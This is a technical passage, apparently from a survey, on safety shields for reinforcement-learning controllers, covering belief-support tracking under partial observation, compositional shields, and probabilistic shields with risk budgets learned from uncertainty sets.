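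A progress group adds this knowledge to the overapproximating model. It consists of a set of states G and a set of actions U, with the guarantee that the system cannot stay in G forever while the controller uses only actions from U. In the example, G contains the cells from 18 to 20 degrees and U contains only "heat". The resulting model is an augmented finite transition system, which is a nondeterministic transition system with additional liveness conditions (Sun, Ozay and colleagues, 2014, *Efficient control synthesis for augmented finite transition systems*). That paper demonstrates its algorithms on temperature control in buildings. Ozay, Liu and colleagues had already used such models for systems that switch between several modes, each with polynomial dynamics, in *Computing Augmented Finite Transition Systems to Synthesize Switching Protocols* (2013).

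The worst-case algorithm needs one more rule to use a progress group. Let Z be the set of states from which the goal is already guaranteed. The algorithm may add a subset H of G to Z if every state in H has an action in U whose possible successors all lie in H or Z. If the controller takes these actions while the run is in H, the run cannot stay there forever, because H is part of G, and it can leave only into Z.

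In the example, suppose the goal is to reach 20 degrees and H contains the two cells below it. Under "heat", the only possible successors of these cells are the cells themselves and the goal cell, so the algorithm adds both cells in H. The promise does not specify where the system goes when it leaves the group, as a certain transition would, so the algorithm gets that information from the overapproximation.

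A fair controller is not enough here. If it alternates between heating and letting the room cool, it takes both actions infinitely often, but the temperature may hover around 18.5 degrees forever. The shield must restrict the controller to actions from U until the run leaves the group, or at least limit how often the controller may take other actions.

A progress group requires no randomness, and its guarantee covers every run. But the group has to come from knowledge about the real system, such as the minimum heating rate. Bonet and colleagues' constraint that a repeatedly lowered counter eventually reaches zero also relies on such knowledge, and either can be wrong. If the engineers declared {r} a progress group under "push", the algorithm would again guarantee that the first cart reaches g, but on the real track the cart would still roll back from the ramp.

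## When the current state is not fully observed

A shield needs the state s to look up ν(s). Sensor readings often fit several states, for example when both ends of a corridor look the same. The standard model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the controller receives an observation after each step instead of the state. The shield then has to work with the belief support, the set of states the system may be in given the actions and observations so far.

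### Tracking a set of states

Let Obs(t) be the set of observations that state t can produce. If the system may be in any state of a set B, the controller takes action a and the sensors report z, the new belief support is

U(B, a, z) = { t : t ∈ Post(s, a) for some s ∈ B, and z ∈ Obs(t) }.

To update B, a tracker follows every arrow labelled a from every state in B, then discards any of the states it reaches that cannot produce z. This requires the graph but no probabilities.

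Suppose a robot drives on a platform of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, with a drop at either end (cells 0 and 5). At each step it must move one cell left or right. Its only sensor is an edge detector, which responds on cells 1 and 4. If the robot may be on cell 2 or 3 and moves right, it ends up on cell 3 or 4. The new belief support is {4} if the detector responds and {3} if it does not.

### Why the probabilities do not matter

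A full belief also gives each state a probability. Junges and colleagues rely on the fact that two beliefs with the same support either both win or both lose. To see why, take a policy that depends only on past actions and observations, and let Prₛ(AVOID) be the probability of ever entering a bad state if the run starts in s. For a belief b,

Pr_b(AVOID) = Σ b(s) · Prₛ(AVOID),

where the sum runs over the support of b. All the weights b(s) are positive, so the sum is zero exactly when every Prₛ(AVOID) is zero. In the same way, the probability of reaching the goal is one exactly when it is one from every state in the support. The sizes of the weights make no difference, so a state with a probability of one in a million restricts the shield as much as a state with a probability of 0.9.

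The same formula shows that every subset of a winning set is winning, because shrinking the set only removes terms. But a union of winning sets may not be winning. If the robot's position is known, it is safe on cell 1, because it can go right, and on cell 4, because it can go left. If it could be on either cell, the belief support is {1, 4}, and either move may send it over the drop.

Junges and colleagues therefore compute the winning region on a larger graph whose states are belief supports. Action a leads from B to U(B, a, z) for every observation z that makes this set non-empty. A belief support is bad if it contains a bad state, and is a goal only if all its states are goal states.

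The rule for goals assumes that the sensors can detect the goal. Suppose a cart without sensors keeps pushing at a ramp it can climb. It reaches g with probability one, but from the first push onward its belief support is {r, g}, which never counts as success in the larger graph. Junges and colleagues state that a winning belief always has a winning support in the larger graph, but this example contradicts that claim. The error does not compromise safety, because it can only make the region too small.

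### The avoid proof for tracked sets

On an overapproximating model, the tracker follows too many arrows, so the set it computes may be larger than the true belief support. Let U′ be the update that uses the model's transitions Post′ and observations Obs′, and suppose that

Post(s, a) ⊆ Post′(s, a) and Obs(t) ⊆ Obs′(t)

for all states and actions. If B ⊆ B′, then U(B, a, z) ⊆ U′(B′, a, z), because the tracker on the model follows every real arrow and never discards a state that could really have produced z. By induction, the tracked set always contains the true belief support, as long as the initial set contains every state in which the run may start.

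Let W′ be the winning region of the avoid specification on the model's graph of sets. If the controller takes only allowed actions, a tracked set that starts in W′ stays in W′ and never contains a bad state, by the same induction as for single states. Since the actual state is always in the tracked set, the system never enters a bad state. This result extends the repaired version of Carr and colleagues' Theorem 5 from single states to belief supports.

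The proof assumes that the tracker and the shield use the same model. If the tracker's model leaves out a transition that the real system has, the tracked set can omit the actual state, and the shield then approves actions for states the system is not in. If the tracker uses a looser model than the shield, its sets can grow beyond the winning region, and the shield then has no safe action. The tracker can use a tighter model if that model still contains all real transitions and observations, because its sets are subsets of those the shield's model would give, and subsets of winning sets are winning.

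### How spurious transitions use up the safe actions

Suppose the robot's edge detector is disconnected. The robot starts on cell 2, and in reality every command moves it exactly one cell. The engineers are not sure of this, so their model also allows the wheels to slip and leave the robot where it is.

| Move | Actual cell | Tracked set, exact model | Tracked set, model with slipping |
|---|---|---|---|
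| (start) | 2 | {2} | {2} |
| right | 3 | {3} | {2, 3} |
| left | 2 | {2} | {1, 2, 3} |
| right | 3 | {3} | {1, 2, 3, 4} |

After three moves, no action is safe under the model with slipping, although the robot is on cell 3 and could alternate between cells 2 and 3 forever. Each move adds at least one cell to the tracked set, so a wider platform would only delay the deadlock. The fixpoint computation detects the deadlock in advance and removes every set, so the shield allows no action at the start.

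With full observation, the shield would forbid only "left" on cell 1 and "right" on cell 4, as it does on the exact model, despite the same spurious transitions. Under partial observation, spurious transitions have a second drawback because they also add states to the tracked set, and these states accumulate until an observation removes them.

Reconnecting the edge detector is enough to ensure that the robot always has a safe move. When the tracked set is {2, 3}, moving right changes it to {4} if the detector responds and leaves it at {2, 3} if it does not. The set never contains more than two cells.

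#### Observations the model leaves out

The detector helps only if the model describes it correctly. Suppose the tracked set is {2, 3}, the robot moves from cell 3 to cell 4, and the detector fails to respond. The tracker discards cell 4 and returns {2, 3}, the shield allows another move to the right, and the robot drives over the edge. This can happen even though the model contains every transition of the real system, because the model omits the possibility that the detector fails to respond in cell 4.

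Carr and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the model differ from the real system only in its transition probabilities and rewards. They take the observations as known, which is a strong assumption for a camera or a neural network that classifies objects. If the engineers allow for the detector missing an edge, the absence of a detection no longer rules out cells 1 and 4. The tracked set can then grow as if there were no detector, and the guarantee is lost.

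Junges and colleagues give every state exactly one observation and note that models with random observations can be converted to this form in polynomial time. One way to convert them is to make each state a pair of a position and a sensor reading. A possible misreading then becomes another transition, so the usual definition of overapproximation covers it. The misreading changes only the sensor reading in the pair, which avoids the mistake of modelling a sensor error as a jump of the system itself.

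### Experiments on six grid worlds

Carr and colleagues tested shields for belief supports in six simulated grid worlds with 37 to 5,976 states. In Obstacle, an agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it starts or how far each move takes it, and it observes only whether it is on a trap or at the exit. In Refuel, a rover must not run out of energy. In Avoid and Evade, the agent must keep away from other robots, while in Intercept it tries to catch one. In Rocks, it collects valuable rocks and leaves dangerous ones.

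The table gives the number of violations for REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that learns from whole episodes. The numbers are averages over the six worlds for 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

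In the last two settings, the agent first learned with the shield for 1,000 episodes. To fade the shield out, Carr and colleagues applied it with a probability that fell gradually from one to zero, so the agent occasionally experienced the penalty for an unsafe action. This removed more than 99% of the violations, but not all. They suggest fading out the shield when it is too strict and entering a bad state is unfortunate rather than dangerous.

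An unshielded agent was not safe even when it knew the belief support, the set of states it might be in. At one point in Obstacle, a deep Q-learning agent valued going south at 784, higher than any other action, although this risked a collision from some of those states. When only the risky states remained possible, the value of going south fell to −456. The agent had averaged over the possible states, whereas a shield blocks an action if it is unsafe in any of them.

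The shield also affected how well the agents did their tasks. In Obstacle, an unshielded agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47. In Evade, where Carr and colleagues allowed 350 steps per episode, a random agent reached the goal in only 8% of episodes with a shield and about 1% without one. The shielded agent's low success rate is consistent with the almost-sure guarantee, which sets no time limit. When Carr and colleagues cut Refuel episodes to 13 steps, the unshielded agent performed better because it risked running out of energy while the shielded agent went back to recharge.

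The zero violations are little evidence of what happens when the model is wrong, because Carr and colleagues appear to have computed the shields from the same graphs they simulated. They used a single program, the model checker Storm, to connect the model, the shield and the tracker. In an earlier version of the paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues write that the environments come with a simulator and a belief-support tracker based on Storm. They also warn that a shielded agent may violate the specification if the model's graph differs from the real one, but report no experiment in which it does.

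If the graphs were identical, the theorems already imply zero violations, and the experiment checks that the software implements the shield correctly and measures how a correct shield affects learning. It does not test an overapproximating model, in which the tracked set is too large, or a model that lacks a transition.

### The number of belief supports

A model with n states can have at most 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports, one for each non-empty set of states. Observations reduce this number, because all states in a belief support must be able to produce the latest observation. In Junges and colleagues' benchmarks, the smaller Obstacle maze has 37 states and 4 observations, which gives about 1.1 billion belief supports. The smaller version of Evade, with 4,232 states and 2,202 observations, has a tenth as many belief supports. Enlarging Obstacle from 6 by 6 to 8 by 8 cells raises the number of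 states to 65 and the number of belief supports to about 3 × 10¹⁷.

Deciding whether a belief is winning for an almost-sure reach-avoid specification is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time on some inputs. Computing the shield can take exponential time, but at runtime the tracker stores one set of possible states and follows each transition at most once per update.

Junges and colleagues avoid listing all the sets by using a solver for logical formulas to search for a simple policy, one that depends only on the latest observation. Later policies can switch to any policy already found, so simple policies can win from more sets. They repeat the search until the solver finds nothing new. They store only the largest winning sets, since all subsets of these win too. The final region may be smaller than the largest possible one, but it is productive at every stage,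 so a shield based on it is correct, though it may be too strict.

This method computed a region for all 12 benchmark instances within 15 minutes. For the larger version of Rocks, the region contained about 8 × 10²⁵ belief supports and took 753 seconds to compute. A standard model checker applied to the whole graph of sets solved only three instances and ran out of time or memory on the other nine.

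### Shields for parts of a model

A further way to reduce the cost is to divide the model. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) used factored shields of this kind for planning. In their 2025 paper, Carr and colleagues give a general procedure:

1. Choose core sets of states that together cover the whole model, such as the four quadrants of a grid.
2. Extend each core set to a submodel by adding the states that a single step can reach from it. Make these boundary states absorbing.
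3. Compute a shield for each submodel, in which every bad state in the core or on the boundary counts as bad.
4. At runtime, divide the tracked set among the submodels and allow only the actions that all their shields allow.

The 2025 paper proves that this combined shield allows only runs that never enter a bad state. Each state the system may be in belongs to the core of some submodel, and that submodel contains all of that state's successors. The submodel's shield blocks any action that could lead to a bad state. The argument applies at every step. As before, the guarantee carries over to the real system if the full model overapproximates it.

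The tracker should run on the full model and divide its set afterwards, as the paper describes for execution. The paper also defines a separate tracker for each submodel and says that their sets together always equal the full belief support. But a submodel has no transitions into its core from outside, so its tracker cannot detect that the system has entered from a neighbouring region unless it receives that information from elsewhere.

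#### When the shields have no action in common

The theorem does not guarantee that the combined shield always allows an action. Suppose engineers split the robot's platform into two halves and the tracked set is {1, 4}. The left half's shield allows only "right" and the right half's allows only "left", so no action remains. A shield for the whole platform would avoid such a set where possible, but the separate shields do not account for sets that span both halves.

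The absorbing boundary can cause a deadlock even when the controller observes the state. For an avoid specification, the boundary is optimistic, because a boundary state counts as safe unless it is itself bad, although the paper calls it a "conservative overapproximation". In the example of the car approaching a cliff, suppose one submodel covers distances of four or more cells and another covers shorter distances. A car six cells from the edge at speed 3 can hold its speed and move to three cells from the edge. The far submodel allows this because the new state is on its boundary and is not over the cliff. The car can then no longer stop before the edge, so the near submodel has no safe action.

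The theorem still holds, since no allowed action takes the car over the edge. With full observation, engineers can prevent the deadlock by treating a boundary state as bad whenever it is losing in the neighbouring submodel, then recomputing the shields until they stop changing. Under partial observation, they must also check the sets that span several submodels.

#### Computing times

The table compares a single shield with the compositional method for some of the paper's examples. The limit was 100,000 seconds.

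| World | States in full model | Time for single shield | States in submodel | Time for compositional shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, size 6 | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle, size 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, size 20 | 401 | over limit | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, size 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel, size 16 | 4,609 | over limit | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Intercept, size 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
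| Intercept, size 16 | 49,235 | over limit | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

Dividing the model clearly helps with all but the smallest examples. The paper describes environments two orders of magnitude larger than before, but the largest increase in the number of states in the table is about fivefold, for Intercept. The number of belief supports can grow much faster than the number of states.

Agents with compositional shields also had no violations. During learning, they succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. After learning, both succeeded in 95%. For unshielded agents, the paper reports 3,153 and 1,023 violations. These are exactly the averages from the 2023 study, although the paper uses only four of that study's six worlds, so the figures were probably copied.

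### Reaching the goal across submodels

For reach-avoid specifications, the 2025 paper gives a procedure but no theorem. Most submodels contain no goal state, so they need substitute goals. The procedure builds a graph with an edge from one submodel to another if a single step can lead from the first into the second. A boundary state becomes a substitute goal if the graph has a path from the submodel it lies in to the real goal. Each local shield then ensures that a fair controller reaches one of its substitute goals with probability one.

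These local guarantees do not imply a global one, even if the model is exact. Suppose that on some track the first cart really can slip into the pit on the short route and cannot climb the ramp. Let the submodels have the cores {s}, {r} and {g, x}. The submodel of s connects to the one with the goal, because "short" may lead to g. The submodels of s and r also connect to each other, so r and s serve as substitute goals for each other. The shields block "short" but allow "long" and "back", both local specifications hold, and the cart circles forever. The algorithm for the whole model correctly finds that only g is winning.

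Making g the only goal for s would forbid such loops. The shield would then find no safe action at s, but arriving at s would still count as a success in the submodel of r. The failure occurs because the connections between submodels record only that a step into the next region exists, not that the controller can take it safely or continue from where it arrives.

A sound version could work backwards from the submodel that contains the goal. A boundary state would become a substitute goal only after it had been shown to be winning in the next submodel, so every crossing would bring the system closer to the goal. With full observation, this rules out the cart's loop. Under partial observation, some states in the tracked set may cross a boundary while others do not, and the local shields may then block each other's paths to the goal. A theorem would have to show that the actions allowed by all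 of these shields still leave every such set a path to the goal.

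## Guarantees with a probability threshold

Some systems cannot rule out a violation. A drone that shares the airspace with other aircraft may face a small risk of collision whatever it does, in which case its winning region for the avoid specification is empty. Engineers can instead set a limit p and require only Pr(AVOID) ≤ p.

Such a limit often needs a time horizon, because an event with a small probability in every step eventually happens, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out. If the drone crashes with probability 0.001 per step, the probability of a crash is 0.095 within 100 steps and 0.63 within 1,000 steps. The horizon can be the length of the mission or the expected life of the battery.

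### From lists of transitions to uncertainty sets

A transition graph can't be used to check a probability threshold, because it records which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. In the first cart's model, "short" can lead to g or x, and the graph is the same whether the cart slips on half of its attempts or one in a million. So even a graph-preserving model is no longer enough.

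When engineers don't know the exact probabilities, they can replace the list of next states with an uncertainty set 𝒫(s, a) of probability distributions, which they assume contains the true distribution for action a in state s. For example, they may know that the cart slips with a probability between 0.02 and 0.05. An MDP with such sets is called a robust MDP, or an interval MDP if each set is defined by lower and upper bounds on the individual probabilities. It works like a game in which the controller picks an action, an opponent picks a distribution from the set, and the next state is drawn from that distribution.

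If every set contains the true distribution, the real system is the special case in which the opponent always picks the true one. For any policy, therefore,

Pr(AVOID) ≤ sup_θ Pr_θ(AVOID) and Pr(REACH) ≥ inf_θ Pr_θ(REACH),

where θ ranges over the opponent's strategies. A bound proved for the worst strategy thus holds in the real system, for reaching a goal as well as for avoiding bad states. Enlarging the sets only gives the opponent more choices, so it can weaken the bounds but not make them false.

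Suppose the engineers know only that a push at the ramp succeeds with a probability between 0 and 0.2. The opponent can then pick 0, so the computation cannot guarantee that the cart reaches g. If the engineers can raise the lower bound to 0.05, the coin-tossing cart reaches g with probability one against every opponent, after at most 61 steps on average. A positive lower bound has the same effect as a certain transition in the two-sided models.

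A plain overapproximating graph is the extreme case in which 𝒫(s, a) contains every distribution over the listed successors. The opponent can then choose any successor with probability one, so the model reduces to the worst-case game. If the controller plays optimally, the worst-case probability of a violation is 0 inside the avoid region W′ and 1 outside it, so raising the limit from 0 to 0.05 would add no states. At the opposite extreme, each set contains one distribution and the model is an ordinary MDP.

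The opponent chooses separately for each state and action, which can make the bounds pessimistic. Suppose a steady wind makes either the left track or the right track dangerous, but never both. The opponent can still make both dangerous. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accept this pessimism because computing optimal policies for sets that depend on each other is NP-hard in general.

### Why limiting each action does not limit the total

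Many probabilistic shields evaluate one action at a time. An action's risk is the probability of a violation if the controller takes it and then acts as safely as possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) compares this risk with that of the safest available action. Its δ-shield allows an action if δ times the action's risk is no greater than the lowest risk available. Setting δ to 1 allows only the safest actions, and setting it to 0 allows all of them. When the safest action carries no risk, any positive δ blocks every risky action. Other shields limit risk to a fixed value or to a fixed amount above the lowest risk.

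*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with an MDP in which the probability of a bad state must not exceed 0.1 within four steps. A policy meets this limit if it takes a risky action B at most once and otherwise takes action A. The article considers three ways to treat B in the second state:

1. Allow B, because the controller can still meet the limit by always taking A afterwards.
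2. Allow B only if the controller did not take it in the first state.
3. Never allow B.

The article adopts the rule that always allows B, and notes that a controller can then take B in every step and violate the limit. For example, if B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and A never does, taking B four times gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344. The shield allows B each time on the assumption that the controller will be careful from then on, but it never enforces this.

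Banning B works in this MDP, but the same approach can block every action in other systems, even when safe policies exist. The rule that remembers earlier uses of B respects the limit. However, according to the article, such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they block actions because of earlier risks that did no harm.

Judging actions one at a time is still common. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that connects shield computation to standard reinforcement learning software. One of its code examples uses a horizon of 15 steps and a threshold of 0.05. This threshold applies to each action, so it does not mean that at most 5% of runs will be unsafe. If no action meets the threshold, the pre-shield allows the least risky ones. Users who need a worst-case guarantee can replace probabilities with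 an opponent's choices.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimated an interval MDP during the controller's training and updated the shield from it. With a limit of 5% for each action, the final policy in a simulated aircraft task was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The rate may have exceeded 5% because the shield ignored past risk, because it fell back on the safest available actions when none met the limit, or because the method used to estimate the intervals has no statistical guarantee.

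The horizon, or how many steps the shield looks ahead, mattered even more. In the Crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding, risky one, then follows it for 100 steps. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes when the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, and in none when it looked ahead 100 or more. In another task, where the agent must not fall into a gravity well, extending the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

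### Shields that limit the total risk

One repair is to divide the permitted risk among the time steps. *RECREG* gives each step t a limit εₜ, with the limits summing to at most ε. The shield allows the controller's action at step t if the risk of taking it and then switching to a backup policy is below εₜ. Otherwise the backup policy acts. Each violation that occurs after the controller has acted can be assigned to the last step at which the controller acted before it. The probability of a violation assigned to step t is below εₜ, so the total probability of these violations is at most ε. If the backup policy is itself risky from the start, its risk must be added to this bound.

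Dividing the permitted risk equally among steps can leave much of it unused. In a 100-step episode with a total limit of 0.1, each step has a limit of 0.001. The shield then blocks an action with a risk of 0.002 even if the controller has taken no risk before.

Heck and colleagues show that a shield that receives only the history and the controller's current choice cannot always guarantee safety without interfering with safe controllers. Suppose a railway switch sends a cart left or right with equal probability. On each side the cart can take a safe track or a shortcut that always ends in a pit, and the probability of ending in a pit may be at most 0.5. A controller that takes the shortcut on only one side meets this limit. But if the shield allows both shortcuts, a controller that takes the shortcut on both sides always ends in a pit, and if the shield blocks one of them, it interferes with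 a controller that meets the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield of this kind is both safe and free of such interference. This conflict does not arise when the limit is zero, as the fixpoint shield for the avoid specification shows.

A shield therefore has to make an assumption about the branches that the run did not take. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour on those branches, so it allows both shortcuts and can exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the riskiest behaviour and blocks both. A safe shield that is less restrictive than the pessimistic one allows one shortcut and blocks the other.

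Heck and colleagues build such shields by starting with one that allows only the safest actions, then going through a log of situations and choices. They add a choice only if the riskiest controller that the enlarged shield allows still meets the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, since adding one shortcut early can rule out a better one later. They can also build the shield during operation, but must wait until an episode ends to add anything. If the shield changed during the episode, it could allow whichever shortcut the controller selected on the cart's side, and all carts would end in the pit.

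The table shows some of their results for controllers trained only for reward. Each cell gives the probability of a violation. For the shields, a second number gives the share of the controller's choices that the shield allowed. The per-action shield allows a fixed increase in risk.

| Task | Limit | No shield | Only safest actions | Per-action shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
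| Power management | 0.01 | 0.479 | 0.000 (77.1%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.010 (79.2%) |
| Power management | 0.2 | 0.479 | 0.000 (77.1%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.097 (90.8%) |
| Small drone task | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.000 (20.7%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.200 (65.6%) |
| Large drone task | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0.000 (16.0%) | 0.139 (91.5%) | 0.200 (74.3%) |

In the power management task, the per-action shield blocked nothing and exceeded a limit of 0.01 by a factor of almost 50. In the large drone task, it met the limit and allowed more than the shield built from the log, but its construction did not guarantee this. All these shields require the exact MDP.

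### A risk budget that works for uncertainty sets

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit the total risk when only uncertainty sets are known. Their shield extends the approach of *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which assumes a known MDP.

They first compute an upper bound β(s) on the probability of a violation from each state s, assuming that the controller acts as safely as possible and the opponent does its worst. The bound comes from the robust Bellman operator, which turns a function β into a new function ℬβ:

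(ℬβ)(s) = 1 if s is a bad state, and otherwise

(ℬβ)(s) = min_a sup_{μ ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σₜ μ(t) β(t).

For each action, the supremum is the highest expected risk over the possible distributions μ. In an interval MDP, the distribution that attains it gives the riskiest next states as much probability as the bounds permit. The minimum is the lowest of these worst cases across all actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call β inductive if (ℬβ)(s) ≤ β(s) in every state. Any inductive β is an upper bound on the worst-case risk, just as any inductive invariant was enough for an avoid shield. The smallest inductive β equals the worst-case risk.

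The shield then keeps a budget y, which starts at p. In state s, the controller chooses an action a and proposes a budget v(t) for every possible next state t, where v(t) lies between β(t) and 1. The shield allows the choice if

sup_{μ ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σₜ μ(t) v(t) ≤ y.

If the controller chooses at random, the average of the left side over its choices must not exceed y. When the system moves to t, v(t) becomes the new budget.

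Under this rule the expected budget never rises, whatever the opponent does. In a bad state β is 1, so the budget there is also 1. The probability of being in a bad state after n steps is therefore at most the expected budget after n steps, which is at most p. Bad states are absorbing and the bound holds for every n, so the total probability of a violation is at most p. At least one action is always allowed, because the budget in s is always at least β(s), which is enough for the safest action with v = β.

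#### A two-step example

A cart has to pass two pits. At each one it can take a safe detour or a short track, on which it slips into the pit with a probability between 0.02 and 0.05. The probability of falling into a pit during the whole trip must be at most 0.08. A shield that applied this limit to each action separately would allow both short tracks, since the risk of each is at most 0.05. But the risk for the whole trip could then be as high as 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, which is above the limit.

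With a budget, the cart starts at y = 0.08. If it takes the first short track, the worst case is a slip with probability 0.05, and the budget in the pit is 1. The budget v for the second pit must satisfy

0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · v ≤ 0.08,

so v is at most 0.03/0.95 ≈ 0.0316. The second short track would need a budget of 0.05, so the shield does not allow the cart to take it for certain. It does allow the cart to take it with probability 0.0316/0.05 ≈ 0.632 and the detour otherwise.

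| At the first pit | Largest remaining budget | At the second pit | Allowed | Worst-case total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detour | 0.08 | short track | yes | 0.05 |
| short track | 0.0316 | detour | yes | 0.05 |
| short track | 0.0316 | short track with probability 0.632 | yes | 0.08 |
| short track | 0.0316 | short track | no | 0.0975 |

If the true probability of slipping is 0.03, the randomized policy has a total risk of about 0.048. This differs from 0.08 because the exact probability is unknown when the policy is computed.

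The cart's budget falls after the first short track even though the cart did not slip. The limit applies to all runs together, so the runs that pass the first pit safely have to offset those that do not. This is the rule that accounts for earlier uses of B, here recorded as a single number.

#### Soundness and optimality

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows keeps the probability of a violation at or below p. The theorem requires the sets to contain the true distributions and β to be inductive and at most p at the start. It does not require a fair controller. The specification can be any safety formula of linear temporal logic, a language for requirements on whole runs. An automaton tracks the formula alongside the model. The theorem therefore also covers reaching a goal by a deadline with at least a given probability.

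The shield can use a smaller model that omits whatever is irrelevant to safety. This model can merge states only if they have the same labels and available actions, and the same sets of probabilities for moving to each merged group.

The optimality theorem concerns reward. For every policy that meets the limit against all opponents, there is a policy allowed by the shield whose expected reward is nearly as high. The possible loss is proportional to

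d / (d + p − β(s₀)),

where s₀ is the starting state and d is the largest difference between β and the exact worst-case risk. With an exact β the loss is zero. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and β(s₀) is strictly below p. It also assumes that each sequence of states and actions in the smaller model corresponds to at most one sequence in the full model, which is trivially true if the smaller model merges nothing.

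This result is consistent with Heck and colleagues' impossibility theorem because the controller gives the shield more information. At the railway switch, the controller must propose budgets for both sides before the cart moves. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, and the average is 0.5 either way. The proposal determines which shortcut the shield will allow.

A separate theorem compares the shielded controller with the best safe policy for the true MDP. The possible loss also depends on how far the distributions in the sets can be from the true ones, and on how far a policy can exceed the required safety. If rewards are undiscounted, the learned model must also be graph-preserving, which the safety theorem does not require.

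### Learning the sets from samples

A single estimate of each probability is not enough to guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. Suppose the cart in the example really slips with probability 0.05, and the engineers estimate this probability from 100 trials. There is about a 44% chance that they see at most four slips and so estimate the probability at 0.04 or lower. The estimated total risk of two short tracks is then at most 0.0784, so a shield built on this estimate allows both tracks, although the true risk is 0.0975.

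Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for bounding an unknown probability from counts of successes and failures. For four slips in 100 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 0.011 to 0.099. A shield using this upper bound would not allow the cart to take even one short track with probability 1.

All the intervals must be correct at the same time. If each one fails with probability at most τ and the model has ψ transitions, all of them hold with probability at least 1 − ψτ. For 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, τ is 0.00005. The upper bound for an outcome that never occurred is then about 0.10 after 100 trials and about 0.0011 after 10,000. This bound never reaches zero, so the method also requires knowing either which transitions exist or a minimum probability for every existing transition.

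The limit p applies to the runs of a system whose sets are correct, while the confidence applies to the data collection, which happens once. If the data happen to be misleading, the guarantee can fail for every run that uses the shield.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learn an interval MDP from a fixed dataset. They assume the MDP's graph is known and compute the worst-case probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. Their intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but often less precise. At the same confidence, the margin on each estimate is 0.23 after 100 trials and 0.023 after 10,000. The shield checks that the controller can still reach the target with the required probability from the current state, but by design it does not count risk already taken. Correct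 intervals therefore don't by themselves limit the total risk of a run.

### Experiments with learned shields

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield on six tasks. For each task, they took between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action and set the overall confidence to 95%.

| Task | Requirement | Required probability | States in the shield's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | use the fast mode at most 50 times | 0.5 | 1,040 |
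| Media streaming, alternative | keep a danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 | 2,222 |
| Bomb grid | never enter a bomb cell | 0.5 | 225 |
| Bomb grid with medics | reach a medic within 10 steps of a bomb and stay there for another step | 0.99 | 4,950 |
| Pacman | never meet the ghost | 0.95 | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pacman | never meet the ghost | 0.5 | 4,624 |

The paper compares four shields: one built from the exact MDP, one from point estimates, and two from uncertainty sets. Of the last two, one was built using the MDP's graph and the other using only a minimum transition probability. Both shields with uncertainty sets met the required probability wherever they could be built. The shield with point estimates often led to high rewards but frequently missed the required probability at small and moderate sample sizes. The paper plots these violations but does not list exact rates.

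With few samples, the shields with uncertainty sets were safer than required and earned less reward. In slippery Pacman, the sets were at first so large that no shield could meet the limit. As the number of samples grew, rewards approached those of the shield with the exact MDP.

The measured safety rates are rough because each evaluation used only 15 episodes and the results are averages over three training runs. In Pacman, where the limit is 5%, a controller that met the ghost in 10% of episodes would still have about a one-in-five chance of avoiding it in all 15. The main evidence that the shields respect their limits is therefore the proof, while the experiments show how much the shields' caution reduces reward.

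The optimality theorem does not apply to all six tasks. In Pacman, the shield's model leaves out the coins, but Pacman's path determines which coins remain, so each sequence in the smaller model still corresponds to one in the full model. In the alternative streaming task, the model leaves out the data buffer's level, which changes at random, so the theorem's assumption fails, although the safety guarantee still holds. The implementation also splits the budget by a fixed heuristic, which adds the same margin to β(t) for every next state and caps the result at 1. A controller trained this way may get less reward than the best policy the shield allows.

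## How overapproximating models are built and what their looseness costs

The positions and speeds of real vehicles vary continuously, so engineers have to turn them into a finite graph before they can compute a shield. A graph that includes every real transition almost always includes spurious ones too. Spurious transitions cannot make an avoid guarantee false, but they can cause the shield to block safe actions or leave no winning region.

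### Dividing the states into cells

Engineers usually build the graph the way they build the possible transitions in the two-sided models. They divide the state space into cells, typically the boxes of a rectangular grid, and label a cell bad if it contains any bad state. For each cell C and action a, they compute a set R(C, a) that contains every state reachable from C in one step under a, and add a transition from C to every cell that this set touches.

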